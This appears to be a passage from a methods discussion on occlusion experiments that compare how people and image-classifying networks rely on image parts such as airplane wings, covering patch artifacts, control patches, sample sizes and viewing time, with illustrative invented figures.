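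| Participants | Wings covered | Sky covered |
|---|---|---|
| Usually name the wings | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Usually name the sky | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The effect of the wings exceeds that of the sky by 0.28 in the first group but by only 0.02 in the second, so the reasons predict how the two groups differ. If the effects were the same in both groups, "looks like wings" would be true of people and airplanes but would not be evidence of self-knowledge. In the matching check for saliency maps, network A's map should predict the effects on network A better than network B's map does.

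### Errors in removal experiments

The shape of a removed patch can reveal what the image shows. If a researcher cuts out an airplane's wings exactly along their edges, people can recognise the airplane from the wing-shaped holes. Covering the wings with ovals of one size avoids this, but also hides some of the sky. An image-editing program can fill the gaps with realistic sky, but it may leave traces or paint in a new object, which adds a feature as well as removing one.

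People may also see a patch as something in front of the airplane and imagine the hidden wing, while a network may treat the patch as part of the airplane. A smaller effect on people would then show that they cope better with obstructed views, not that they rely less on wings. Repeating the experiment with the patch filled in several ways, including some that don't look like an object, would help to distinguish these explanations.

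The control patch should cover a part of the object that is as detailed as the part being tested and about as far from the centre of the picture. A patch of empty sky hides almost nothing, so any part of the airplane would seem important by comparison.

A result of "no effect" requires many answers. With $n$ answers for each version, the standard error of an effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{control}}(1-p_{\text{control}}) + p_r(1-p_r)}{n}}.$$

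For the tail in the first invented table, 50 answers per version give a standard error of 0.06, so the measured effect of 0.02 is compatible with a true effect as large as 0.14. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 in either direction takes about 300 answers per version, and more if the same people answer repeatedly. The network's effect of 0.025 for the wings comes from a single photograph out of 40, which is too little evidence to claim that the network uses the wings even slightly.

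Viewing time can also change how people classify an image. Short displays make the task hard enough for a missing wing to affect performance, but participants who type reasons can usually look at the picture for as long as they like. People might recognise the overall outline in 100 milliseconds and check the wings only when they have more time. The reasons should therefore come from people who saw the photographs for the same short time.

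Some reasons don't name a part of the image that a researcher can cover. If a participant says that an animal is an ape because it has no tail, the researcher has to add a tail and see whether the label changes. If the reason is "familiarity", the researcher could show some participants similar photographs beforehand and test whether they recognise new ones more accurately.
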